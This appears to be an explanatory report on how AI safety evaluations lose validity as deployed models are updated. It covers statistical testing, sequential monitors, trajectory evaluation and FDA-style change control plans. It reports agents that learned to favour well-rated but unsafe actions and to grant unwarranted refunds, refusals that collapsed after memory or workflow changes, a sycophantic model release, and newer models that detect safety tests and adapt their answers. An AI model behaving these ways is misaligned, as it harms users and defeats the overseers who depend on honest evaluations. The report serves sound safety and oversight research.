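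An agent can also learn harmful behaviour from actions that were rated well. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a record of past actions and their ratings. In more than 60 per cent of 40 test cases, top models chose an action that had earned good ratings over one that served the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the record, none of the models made an unsafe choice.

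In a longer simulation, a customer service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds and then suddenly got worse, so a test at round 50 would have missed the decline. Its exact size is uncertain because the researchers used only ten test questions at each point. The logs suggest a plausible cause. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to please customers.

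| What the agent changed | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, after three rounds of software problems | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests | Refused 54.4% |
| Workflow, after 20 rounds of optimisation | Qwen2.5-72B | Refused 36.3% of harmful coding requests | Refused 5.6% |

The optimised system wrote three answers independently and then combined them, a workflow change that looked harmless. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was harmful.

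The experiments on tools are weaker evidence of change over time. Across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, but the rate may have been just as high from the start. All these studies tested agents on benchmarks, without the extra filters a commercial product would usually have. Still, the studies show that a system can become much less safe without an attacker or any harmful training data.

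### How well lost safety can be restored

Some of this damage is easy to repair. Wang and colleagues eliminated the misalignment that a model had developed after training on insecure code by training it on 200 good examples. Good examples on unrelated subjects could also help. Vetter and colleagues brought misaligned models back to nearly their original behaviour by adjusting individual persona features while the models ran.

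Harmful changes may also become easier to detect. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, problems with training could sometimes be seen in the toxic persona feature before they appeared in the model's answers. A developer could check this feature after every update, though the check would only catch problems that affect the feature.

Preventing the damage during training looks harder. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules, hoping a model could learn a narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. They found none that gave clearly better behaviour while letting the model learn the task equally well.

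Shao and colleagues had only partial success in making agents that had changed themselves safer. Safety training after the self-training raised one model's score on a safety test from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original score. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, compared with 99.4 per cent originally. The best result came from telling agents to check outside software for danger before adopting it. Qwen3-235B then rejected 69 per cent of malicious samples, up from 7.28 per cent.

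### Fast updates as a remedy

Fast updates let developers correct models quickly, and many updates make models safer. For example, GPT-6.2 followed the rules for conversations with teenagers far more reliably than GPT-6. A rule that delayed every update for a full assessment would have kept GPT-6 in use for longer. Making OpenAI spend weeks testing the removal of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would also have been counterproductive, because OpenAI was returning to a version it already knew.

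How quickly developers corrected the faults described above varied a great deal.

| Fault | Time from release to correction | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's old instructions | 16 hours | Offensive public posts |
| Length limit in Claude Code | 4 days | User complaints, then broader tests |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | About 5 days | Early use and user feedback |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 8 days | Investigation after user complaints |
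| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | 15 days | User complaints |
| Claude requests on the wrong servers | 30 days | Investigation after user complaints |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 34 days | User complaints |
| Goblins | At least four months to remove the cause | Complaints from users and staff |

Corrections were usually quick to make, and most of the delay was in noticing a problem, connecting it to a particular change and deciding that it was serious enough to justify reversing the change. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o, while Anthropic took more than a week just to find and confirm the cause of the deleted reasoning.

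Noticing these faults depended heavily on people being annoyed by them. Users complained about forgetfulness, strange characters and excessive praise because these made the product worse for them, and everyone could see Grok's posts. Weaker refusals would make the product better for people who exploit them, and most other users would never find out. Fast repair therefore works well for faults that bother users, but poorly for faults that hurt only third parties, unless the developer tests for them.

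### Whether a small update has crossed a capability threshold

No routine update is publicly known to have pushed a model over a threshold for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra, was a new flagship. The faults in the table that reached deployed models made them ruder, more flattering or less competent. The experiments mainly measured what models were willing to do rather than what they could do.

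This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because no one would know that a small update had crossed a threshold unless they tested it for dangerous capabilities. In 2025 OpenAI described such tests as a step for "potentially frontier models", separate from the checks that every ChatGPT update went through. Training in one area can also improve another. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence that adding code to a model's initial training improves its reasoning in ordinary language. A series of coding updates might improve a related ability that nobody was measuring, though no one has shown this raising a deployed model's abilities to a dangerous level.

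Weaker refusals could still raise the risk from a model that is already above a threshold, such as the ChatGPT variant of GPT-6.2. No developer has reported a routine update that caused refusals to collapse in such a model. The closest evidence comes from the Qwen coding agent and its notes on ordinary software problems.

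## How long a safety evaluation stays valid

A refusal test can reveal a collapse in refusals only if testers run it on the version people are using. If a developer tests a model in January and updates it in March, the result applies to the January version and may not hold for the updated one. In early 2026, two researchers argued that when a model keeps changing, a test result stops being valid at some point, but nobody knows when.

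### The argument that evaluations expire

Fazl Barez made the argument in his January essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Stephanie Chan, another AI researcher, made a similar one in a set of slides in February. It has four steps:

1. A test result describes the version that the testers examined.
2. The version that users get changes afterwards.
3. Its behaviour may change too.
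4. The result therefore lapses, at an unknown rate.

Barez gives the example of testing whether a model can help someone develop a biological weapon. If the model learns from its users, the evaluation "has a half-life", because after enough learning the model is no longer the one that was tested. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan argues that nobody can assume results from before release still hold for a changing model, and that current evaluations are too expensive to repeat continually.

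Safety evaluation results can be inaccurate even for the version tested, and later updates add to that error. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test settings. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued on 13 November that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

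Deployed models can change within weeks or even hours. The ordinary ChatGPT model changed after about seven weeks in autumn 2026, and Cursor can replace its Composer model every five hours. Cursor Tab, the company's code completion tool, has gone through an update cycle every one and a half to two hours, according to *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of letting deployed systems keep learning. Each update produces a separate version, which testers could in principle examine.

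The third step needs the word "may" because many updates presumably leave most test results roughly unchanged. Others can change behaviour a great deal, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o showed.

The conclusion is therefore a little too strong. An old result becomes weaker evidence with each update, and the developer needs a reason to keep relying on it. That reason could be a comparison of the updated model with the version that was assessed, or an argument that the update could not have affected the ability being evaluated.

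Suppose, for simplicity, that each update has a 1 per cent chance of moving some behaviour outside the range that the testers accepted, regardless of earlier updates. The chance that the evaluation result still holds after *n* updates is then 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half after 69 updates. A model updated every six hours would reach that half-life in 17 days, while one updated every seven weeks would take more than nine years. Large releases are probably riskier. If each release had a 10 per cent chance of causing such a change, a model updated every seven weeks would reach the half-life after about seven releases, or 11 months.

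These percentages are invented. No developer has published real ones, which would also differ between behaviours. In known cases, updates changed manners and refusals more readily than they added dangerous abilities, so a refusal result probably goes out of date sooner than a biology result. Barez wants evaluators to report "validity horizons" with their results. This is a good idea, but the horizons will be guesses until somebody measures how quickly results go out of date.

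### When updates arrive faster than results

Suppose a full assessment takes two weeks and the developer updates the model every six hours. The finished report then describes a version that is 56 updates old. If each update has a 1 per cent chance of invalidating the result, there is only a 57 per cent chance that the result still holds when the report comes out.

| Time between updates | Updates during a two-week assessment | Updates during a one-day test |
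|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks (ordinary ChatGPT) | 0 | 0 |
| One week | 2 | 0 |
| Six hours | 56 | 4 |
| Five hours (Composer at its fastest) | 67 | 4 |
| Two hours (Cursor Tab) | 168 | 12 |
| One minute | 20,160 | 1,440 |

The last row comes from a scenario in Chan's slides, in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model that learns about the business and updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

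A developer can avoid the mismatch by holding each version back until testers have finished testing it. The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum wait before internal use. A developer would file a fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor, then wait 10 days at first, and perhaps eventually 90, before its staff could use that version for anything except safety testing. Training could continue in the meantime. The post argues that the wait may need to grow because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear in long tasks, in stored memories or in large groups of agents.

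A waiting period delays new versions but doesn't reduce the number that need assessment. A developer that released a version every six hours and gave each a two-week assessment would have 56 assessments under way at once. It could buy more computers for the automated tests, but it could not easily find 56 teams of biosecurity experts. In practice, it would have to assess one version in 56 and release only that one, every two weeks. A waiting period is impossible for a model that learns during use, because each conversation produces the version that handles the next.

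An assessment takes at least as long as the human work it requires. An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. If the participants need eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt the task, the study takes at least eight weeks. Expert red-teamers also need time to learn a model's weaknesses and try out long attacks.

Developers have sometimes allowed much less time than this. OpenAI gave testers six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times report from April 2025. People involved in the tests complained that testing was less thorough and lacked resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* includes OpenAI's defence that it used automated tools and tested "near final" models. Automation may well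 explain part of the difference. But testing a near-final model means that the results apply to a version no customer will use, so the tested and deployed versions already differ at release.

In November 2026, however, OpenAI wrote that its newer safety requirements slow its releases, and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own standards.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

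Automated tests are fast enough for frequent updates, but they need many prompts to detect a small change. Suppose the assessed baseline complies with 1 per cent of harmful requests, and testers want to know whether a new version complies with 2 per cent. The usual approximation for the number of prompts per version is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real rise. Here, n is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts for each version.

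Detecting a rise from 1 to 5 per cent takes about 280 prompts per version, while detecting a rise from 1 to 1.1 per cent takes about 163,000, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Small updates are therefore the hardest to test individually.

A model that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test could still have a true compliance rate just below 1 per cent. Even a model that complies with 1 per cent of such requests will refuse 300 in a row about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. If users send 100,000 such requests a day, a rate just below 1 per cent means nearly 1,000 harmful answers a day.

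A computer can easily send 2,300 prompts every six hours, but a person grading the answers at two minutes each would need 77 hours for one version. Developers therefore often use another model as the judge, and that model's developer may update it without notice. If the score then falls, the product may have become worse, or the judge may have started grading more strictly.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether scores shifted because the model changed or because the judge grading it did. At regular intervals, the current judge regrades a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Since the answers never change, any shift in their scores must come from the judge. In Li's experiments, the method detected an unannounced change of judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the shift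 in 110 of 120 runs.

### False alarms and sequential tests

A test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm for one harmless update in twenty. If a developer runs independent tests on 100 harmless updates, it should expect about five false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99 per cent. Testing each update at the 0.05 per cent level would reduce the chance of any false alarm to about 5 per cent across all 100, but distinguishing 1 per cent compliance from 2 per cent would then require about 5,500 prompts per version.

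Repeatedly checking a single stream of results causes the same problem. Li tried a common industry method that repeats a significance test at the 5 per cent level on the most recent results whenever a new one arrives. It raised a false alarm on 75 per cent of the streams in which nothing had changed.

Sequential testing lets testers check results as often as they like while limiting the risk of a false alarm. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the new version complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests, against the baseline's 1 per cent. Each compliance doubles the money, and each refusal reduces it by about 1 per cent. If the true rate is still 1 per cent, the gains and losses balance on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 per cent. The tester can therefore check after every prompt and raise the alarm at 20 units.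 Six compliances in the first hundred prompts would be enough, since 2⁶ × 0.99⁹⁴ is about 25.

If the true rate has risen to 2 per cent, testers using this bet need around 800 prompts on average to detect the increase. If it has risen to 5 per cent, they need only around 130, so they detect larger increases sooner. The example assumes they already know the baseline's rate.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption by giving the same prompts to both versions. A small neural network learns how the two sets of scores differ and places the bets. The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, producing ten altered versions of each, and tested whether the method detected a change in toxic language. Even for the altered versions of Llama 3 closest to the original, it detected the change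 in almost 80 per cent of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. False alarms stayed below 5 per cent. A regulator could use the method because it requires only ordinary access to the two models. The tester can also set a tolerance so that trivial differences do not count. However, help with a weapon is harder to score automatically than toxic language.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to testers who choose each prompt based on earlier answers, as red-teamers do. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that testers can also average results from several risk areas without the corrections that ordinary significance tests require.

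Sequential testing is only a partial remedy, because a developer that keeps releasing updates has to divide its allowance for errors among all of them. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, give update number *t* a share of 6/(π²*t*²) of the total allowance. If the total is 5 per cent, the first update gets about 3 per cent and the tenth gets 0.03 per cent. The shares never add up to more than the total, however many updates there are, but each update needs stronger evidence than the one before.

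Ma and Wu also measured the drawbacks of a strict test, using simulated robots that learned to push objects. In one of their calculations, a standard statistical method needed 4,229 paired trials to confirm that an update had left an old skill intact. Another method needed only 117, because it accounted for how rarely the old and new versions got different results. With 2,000 trial runs available at each stage, no updates passed under the first method and 32 per cent passed under the second. When the approved updates shaped later learning, even the second method missed 60 per cent of the chances to improve. Those robots succeeded 60 per cent of the time in the end, compared with 100 per cent for robots that kept practising their old tasks and received every update.

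ChatGPT is far more complex than a simulated robot with one action, but a test that blocks every update that hasn't been proven safe would have a similar drawback. It would also block unproven updates that make the model safer.

Sequential detectors can also be unhelpful on real data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that they raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tested. Live data keep changing, so an alarm may be correct but of little use. The paper found no existing rule for responding to alarms that limits the damage from false ones. A developer can avoid some of the alarms caused by changing data by using the same test prompts every time, but the prompts become less useful with repeated use.

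### Tests that become training

Chan warns that a model may adapt to evaluations that developers run on it repeatedly, especially if the evaluation supplies a learning signal. Barez similarly warns that continuous testing could teach a model to pass tests without making it safer. For example, if the coding assistant's testers used ordinary accounts in April, their reactions would have gone into the training data along with everyone else's.

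The developer can prevent this direct leak fairly easily by excluding the testers' accounts from the data, or by testing a copy with its learning switched off and then discarding it.

It is harder to stop the developer itself from fitting the model to the test. If a company trains ten candidate updates and releases the one with the best safety score, part of that score may reflect flaws in the test. Ma and Wu demonstrated this with a simplified, inaccurate simulator of a real system. After a search that used the simulator 256 times, the chosen policy's success rate was about 41 percentage points higher in the simulator than in the real system. New simulated cases did not help, because the simulator was inaccurate on those too. With an accurate simulator, the gap was less than half a percentage point. Similarly, writing new test questions will not help much if the judge that scores the answers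 has a systematic bias.

Models may also recognise tests. Barez imagines a model that learns from its users and becomes more cautious whenever it meets formal questions or systematic probing. Frontier models can already do something similar without learning after release. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI reports that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. Such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect, which makes comparisons between versions harder to interpret. If an update made the coding assistant better at spotting tests, its refusal score could rise while its refusals to real users stayed the same or fell.

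### Checks cheap enough for every update

Chan lists two methods that might still work on a changing model. Online classifiers examine requests and answers while people use the model, so they do not depend on pre-release results. Some of them read the model's internal activity, which costs a fraction as much as using a second language model and works about as well.

Her other candidate is metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model treats equivalent cases alike. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws both by day and by night, and this test stays valid even after the laws change. Similarly, the coding assistant should refuse to write malware whichever programming language the user asks for. But a model that helped with malware in every language would also pass. Chan notes that nobody had yet applied either method to continual learning, and that the two methods would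 probably not be enough.

Barez would rather inspect the model's internal mechanisms. If researchers knew which 50 features produced a model's refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates and might notice damage before it affected the answers. But most current methods for finding such features assume a fixed model, and researchers have no mature way to follow a feature through a long series of updates.

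### Evaluating the path a system takes

In a May 2026 paper, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues assume that nobody can fully test every version of a system that learns separately from each user. They propose that evaluators study trajectories, or how a system's behaviour changes as it gains experience.

In a learning system, each exchange changes the internal state z in a way that depends on the user's input, the system's answer and the feedback it receives. Two copies that start out identical will therefore diverge as they interact with different users. Each answer also influences what the user asks next, which in turn affects how z changes.

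The state may include billions of weights, so evaluators would track a much smaller behavioural profile of capabilities and propensities. For the coding assistant, a very simple profile would have two numbers, its score on exploiting vulnerabilities and its refusal rate. The assistant's trajectory would be the path of these two numbers over months of use.

The researchers want evaluators to build sandboxes, controlled environments in which copies of a system go through many simulated histories. Evaluators would write some of the histories, including attacks. In others, simulated users would react to the copy's answers, or the copy would choose its next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning, measure the profile and let the copy continue.

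If evaluators put 300 copies of the coding assistant through 100 sessions each and measured every copy after every ten sessions, they would obtain 3,000 profiles. Each profile's refusal rate takes 2,300 prompts to measure, so the refusal rates alone would require 6.9 million prompts. This is expensive but possible, and it would let evaluators estimate how often ordinary use weakens the assistant's refusals and how hard an attacker would have to work to get the same effect.

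The developer would also use the records to train a predictive monitor, which would forecast a copy's profile some sessions ahead from its current state and likely next interactions. If the monitor predicted that one user's assistant would soon stop refusing malware requests, the developer could pause that assistant's learning first. The monitor should give well-calibrated probabilities and warn when a copy is becoming hard to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to an earlier study that forecast how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within one conversation. This is the easiest case because the weights stay fixed and the session soon ends.

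The paper proposes all this but contains no experiments, and its authors acknowledge that two features of learning systems could prevent the proposal from working.

### Small differences and separate end states

A forecast is only useful if similar copies of a model with similar experiences end up behaving similarly, and in a chaotic system they do not. Weather forecasters, for example, know the equations that govern the atmosphere, but small measurement errors grow until the forecast is worthless.

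If the difference between two copies of the assistant doubled every ten sessions, a difference of one thousandth of the acceptable limit would reach the limit after 100 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 33 sessions. Nobody knows whether language models that learn from use behave like this, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it plausible because the update steps are highly nonlinear. The sudden decline of the customer service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation is some evidence for it.

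The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, called attractors. Most copies of the assistant might settle into careful behaviour, while a few with unusual histories settle into helping with any request. Stored memories could reinforce such a habit, because the system keeps retrieving and acting on them. If one history in a thousand led to the bad state, a test of 300 simulated histories would miss it about three times in four, whereas an attacker would search for such a history deliberately.

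In both cases, a single example can prove that the problem exists, but good results can't rule it out, however many there are. If every copy in a sandbox behaves well, the system may be safe, or it may still have a rare way of becoming dangerous.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to choose learning methods that are easier to predict. Some update rules make different copies of a model converge. A developer could also limit how much experience a copy accumulates, or stop its learning when the monitor loses track of it. Keeping a system predictable and keeping it from getting stuck sometimes call for opposite measures, because a system that avoids surprises is easier to forecast than one that seeks out novelty, but more likely to settle into a bad state and stay there.

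### Experiments since the proposal

Later work has tested parts of this approach. *Continual Learning Bench* (June 2026) gives systems a sequence of problems and lets them learn as they go, sometimes in a changing environment. It rewards improvement on the tasks but does not measure whether the systems remain safe.

*ContinualDrive* (November 2026) comes closer in method but concerns self-driving cars. It compares a sequence of weight updates with the originally deployed driving planner, counts the cases in which driving gets worse, and reports the worst stage of the sequence. It also repeats the training with different random seeds to show whether a bad result came from the order of the updates or from chance. None of the three earlier driving benchmarks it examined did any of this.

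As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a monitor that forecasts a language model's safety over many sessions. Until someone does, trajectory-centred evaluation is a research programme, and a developer could not base a release decision on it.

### Whether developers need it

Output filters are probably not enough on their own, even though they can block a dangerous answer whatever the model has learned. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect filters to remain useful for clearly harmful outputs but to miss some new abilities or catch them too late. This seems right for gradual or unfamiliar changes. A filter that detects malware will probably still detect it after the assistant's refusals weaken, but it is unlikely to flag it if the assistant starts to approve of careless security.

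Others might reply that developers already explore how a model could behave after release by testing versions with extra fine-tuning or without refusal training. This objection is stronger than the paper acknowledges, because if a model is acceptably safe even when it refuses nothing, losing refusals can't make it unacceptable. The tests give much less protection against abilities that a model picks up after release, because the developer would have to guess what the model will learn and train a test version on it in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that current practice makes too little use of information about how people will use the system.

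The simplest objection is that no frontier developer is known to have deployed a model that updates its weights by learning from its users. Chan also raises the possibility that the problem will largely go away. If researchers find a way for models to learn without forgetting, the same method might preserve safety training.

Systems with memory are already widely used, however, and the Qwen coding agent's own notes alone weakened its refusals. Sandbox testing would also be easiest to start with these systems, because evaluators can save the stored notes, restore them and rerun the next month of use under different conditions.

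## Approving a range of changes in advance

A developer that cannot fully assess every version of a model can ask for approval of a planned set of updates. It describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make them and which tests each new version must pass. An assessor examines this plan once. Later versions can go on sale without another full assessment, as long as the developer keeps to the plan and each version passes its tests. The assessor therefore has to judge both the January version of the coding assistant and the process that will produce the versions from February to June.

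Medical devices are the most developed example. Software that analyzes scans or monitors patients' vital signs can improve when its maker retrains it on new data, but in the United States a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. A maker that follows its plan can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA explained in a webinar that the section covers every type of device, not only those that use AI.

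### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts that an AI plan should contain. The current version, published under the same title in August 2025, keeps all three. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the current version also explains when a change still needs a new application.

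In the description of modifications, the maker lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It says how often updates will come and whether software will install them automatically or a person will decide. It also says whether every device will get the same change or copies will adapt to local conditions, such as each hospital's patients. If copies will differ, the maker has to describe the local conditions that justify the differences.

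The modification protocol covers how the maker collects data, retrains the model, and tests and releases the result. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who train the model. It compares each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version, so small declines cannot add up unnoticed. If a version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release the change, unless it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

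The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what happens if the maker makes all of them. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o shows why the combined effect matters. Each change in it had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the combined update was sycophantic.

The guidance is not binding, but an approved plan has legal force. A maker that departs from the plan will generally be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new application.

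Congress also dealt with the baseline problem. Most AI devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, 96 per cent of them through 510(k). If the older device has a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. A changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

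Plans can cover devices that update themselves. The FDA says it will consider automatic updates, though it recognises that they are more complex, and suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go.

### What a version has to prove

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. To pass, a new version must have significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

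Statisticians call the second condition non-inferiority. Suppose the original detects 90 per cent of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points, so the new version must detect at least 88 per cent. The maker measures 89.5 per cent for the new version. It passes if the test was large enough to put the true figure between 88.4 and 90.6 per cent. With a smaller test, the true figure could be anywhere from 86 to 93 per cent, and the same result would fail.

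A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. An ordinary significance test flags an update only when there is enough evidence that the new version is worse, so a developer can pass by testing very little. If a coding assistant complies with 2 of 100 malware requests, compared with 1 of 100 in January, the difference is not statistically significant. But the true rate could be as high as 6 per cent, so the update would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of one percentage point.

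In the same example, the FDA considers a case where retraining gives the software an unplanned ability. The new version keeps the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, but it can now predict that a patient will become unstable. The maker wants to add this to the device's approved uses. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the maker has to submit a new application, even though the software seems to have improved.

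### How many makers use the plans

Few AI medical devices have had such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent). The consultancy Innolitics found plans for 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 (10 per cent). The two counts may have used different methods, so they do not establish that use is falling. Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who studied devices from 2023 to 2025, called the low use a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

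It is harder to find out how well the plans work. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, an earlier trade report, found little information on whether they were saving makers as much time as hoped. None of these counts measures whether patients are better or worse off. Outside evaluation is difficult because the FDA does not intend to review again the changes made under an approved plan, and the maker keeps the detailed test records.

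At least one maker has used its plan for a substantial update, to software called Fibresolve that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions for the update. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears). It also had to perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. Fibresolve is "locked", meaning it does not learn while doctors use it, so the update is a precedent for distinct new versions rather than for continual learning.

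Vokinger and colleagues, as summarised by Pacchiardi and colleagues, argue that regulators should monitor devices that keep learning after approval and run standardised tests while the learning takes place. This is a fair criticism of relying on a plan alone, because a maker can follow its protocol exactly and still get a bad result if hospitals start using a new scanner or treating different patients. The FDA asks makers for plans to monitor devices in use, but each maker proposes its own tests. Standardised tests would let a regulator compare devices.

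Such tests suit a device that performs one well-defined task much better than a general-purpose model whose copies each learn from a different user.

### The European rule and Anthropic's footnote

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Under Article 43(4), a change to such a system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and described it in the technical documentation. The provider therefore does not have to repeat the assessment when the system makes the change.

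This rule concerns high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models as such. A company that used the coding assistant's model to build a tool for ranking job applicants would probably have a high-risk system, and could use the rule for changes to that tool. The model's developer could not use the rule to avoid updating its assessment of whether the model helps people carry out cyberattacks, because that duty comes from the separate rules for models with systemic risk.

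Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also allows for assessing models as a group. In a footnote to its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says that a developer might provide "a single analysis covering a broad category of models" instead of a new one for each release. For its own Risk Reports, Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and to justify each grouping. The footnote could cover versions that do not exist yet, but the policy does not specify, as a change control plan would, how similar they would have to be or who would check.

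### A plan for the coding assistant

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant wants to release a retrained version every week. It could submit the following plan with the January assessment. All the numbers are invented.

**Permitted changes.** Each week the developer may retrain the assistant by reinforcement learning on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions, and on documentation for newly published software libraries. The developer excludes data from testers' accounts, conversations flagged for abuse, and users' reactions to refusals. The reward formula and the model's size stay the same. The developer saves every snapshot of the model and a record of the data used to train it.

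**Limits.** Every version must stay within these limits, measured from the January baseline:

| Behaviour | January | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with requests for malware | 1% | Below 2% |
| Exploits known vulnerabilities in a standard test | 12% | Below 20% |
| Writes insecure code in ordinary tasks | 8% | Below 10% |
| Claims that code passed a test when it did not | 2% | Below 3% |
| Refuses legitimate security questions | 5% | Below 8% |
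| General capability index | 60 points | Below 80 points |

Before each update, the developer tests the new version against the January baseline and the previous week's version, with the outside filters switched on and off. It has to show that each behaviour is within its limit. It draws the prompts from a hidden collection that it regularly refreshes, and people check a sample of the automated grades. If a version fails, the developer records the failure and does not release that version.

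**Conditions that halt updating.** All updates stop if two versions fail in a month, a serious incident occurs, or the developer discovers that one of the tests no longer works. If the fault has reached users, the developer restores the last version known to be sound. Updates resume only when someone outside the product team approves.

Changes that always need a full assessment include a new underlying model, a new reward, new kinds of training data, a tool that lets the assistant act on a user's machine, a larger reasoning budget, a looser filter, and learning that differs from user to user. A full assessment is also due if testers find a significant ability not predicted in the plan, and after six months in any case.

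Under this plan, the new post-training in March would need a full assessment. The training on user reactions in April could go ahead, but a version that refused malware requests half as often would fail. The command tool, the larger reasoning budget and the looser filter in May would each fall outside the plan, even though none of them changes the weights.

Leaving reactions to refusals out of the training data is meant to keep refusals from weakening in the way Barez expects. But a model can also become more compliant from other data, so the developer still has to measure refusals.

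The refusal test needs about 1,570 prompts per version. With that many, an update whose true compliance rate is still 1 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of passing, while one whose rate has risen to 2 per cent has a 5 per cent chance. Without the rule about failures, the developer could keep making and testing slightly different versions. If 20 such versions all complied 2 per cent of the time, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one passed.

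### Evidence about the process

Before approving the plan, an assessor would need evidence that the weekly training usually produces acceptable versions. The developer could run the same training on batches of old data and measure the results. If 60 such runs all stayed within the limits, the assessor could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one run in twenty would break them.

That is weak protection on its own. If one update in twenty were bad, the chance of at least one bad update in 26 weeks would be 74 per cent. If the tests before release caught 95 per cent of the bad versions, the chance that any would reach users would fall to about 6 per cent. With 300 clean trial runs instead of 60, it would be about 1 per cent. The trial runs and the weekly tests protect users much better together than either does alone.

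These figures are reliable only if next month's data resembles the old data and the table of limits includes every behaviour that matters. The developer can partly check the first assumption by including trial runs on unusual or hostile data. The second is harder to check, because more runs won't reveal a change that nobody measures.

The assessor would also want to know that versions at the edge of the permitted range are safe. The developer could train a test version to exploit more vulnerabilities than the plan allows, remove its refusals, and put it through the full assessment. If even that version could not carry out a serious attack, that would be good evidence that the weaker versions inside the range are safe. The FDA similarly holds that more comprehensive testing of a device may support a broader set of changes.

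### Learning methods that would make a plan easier to keep

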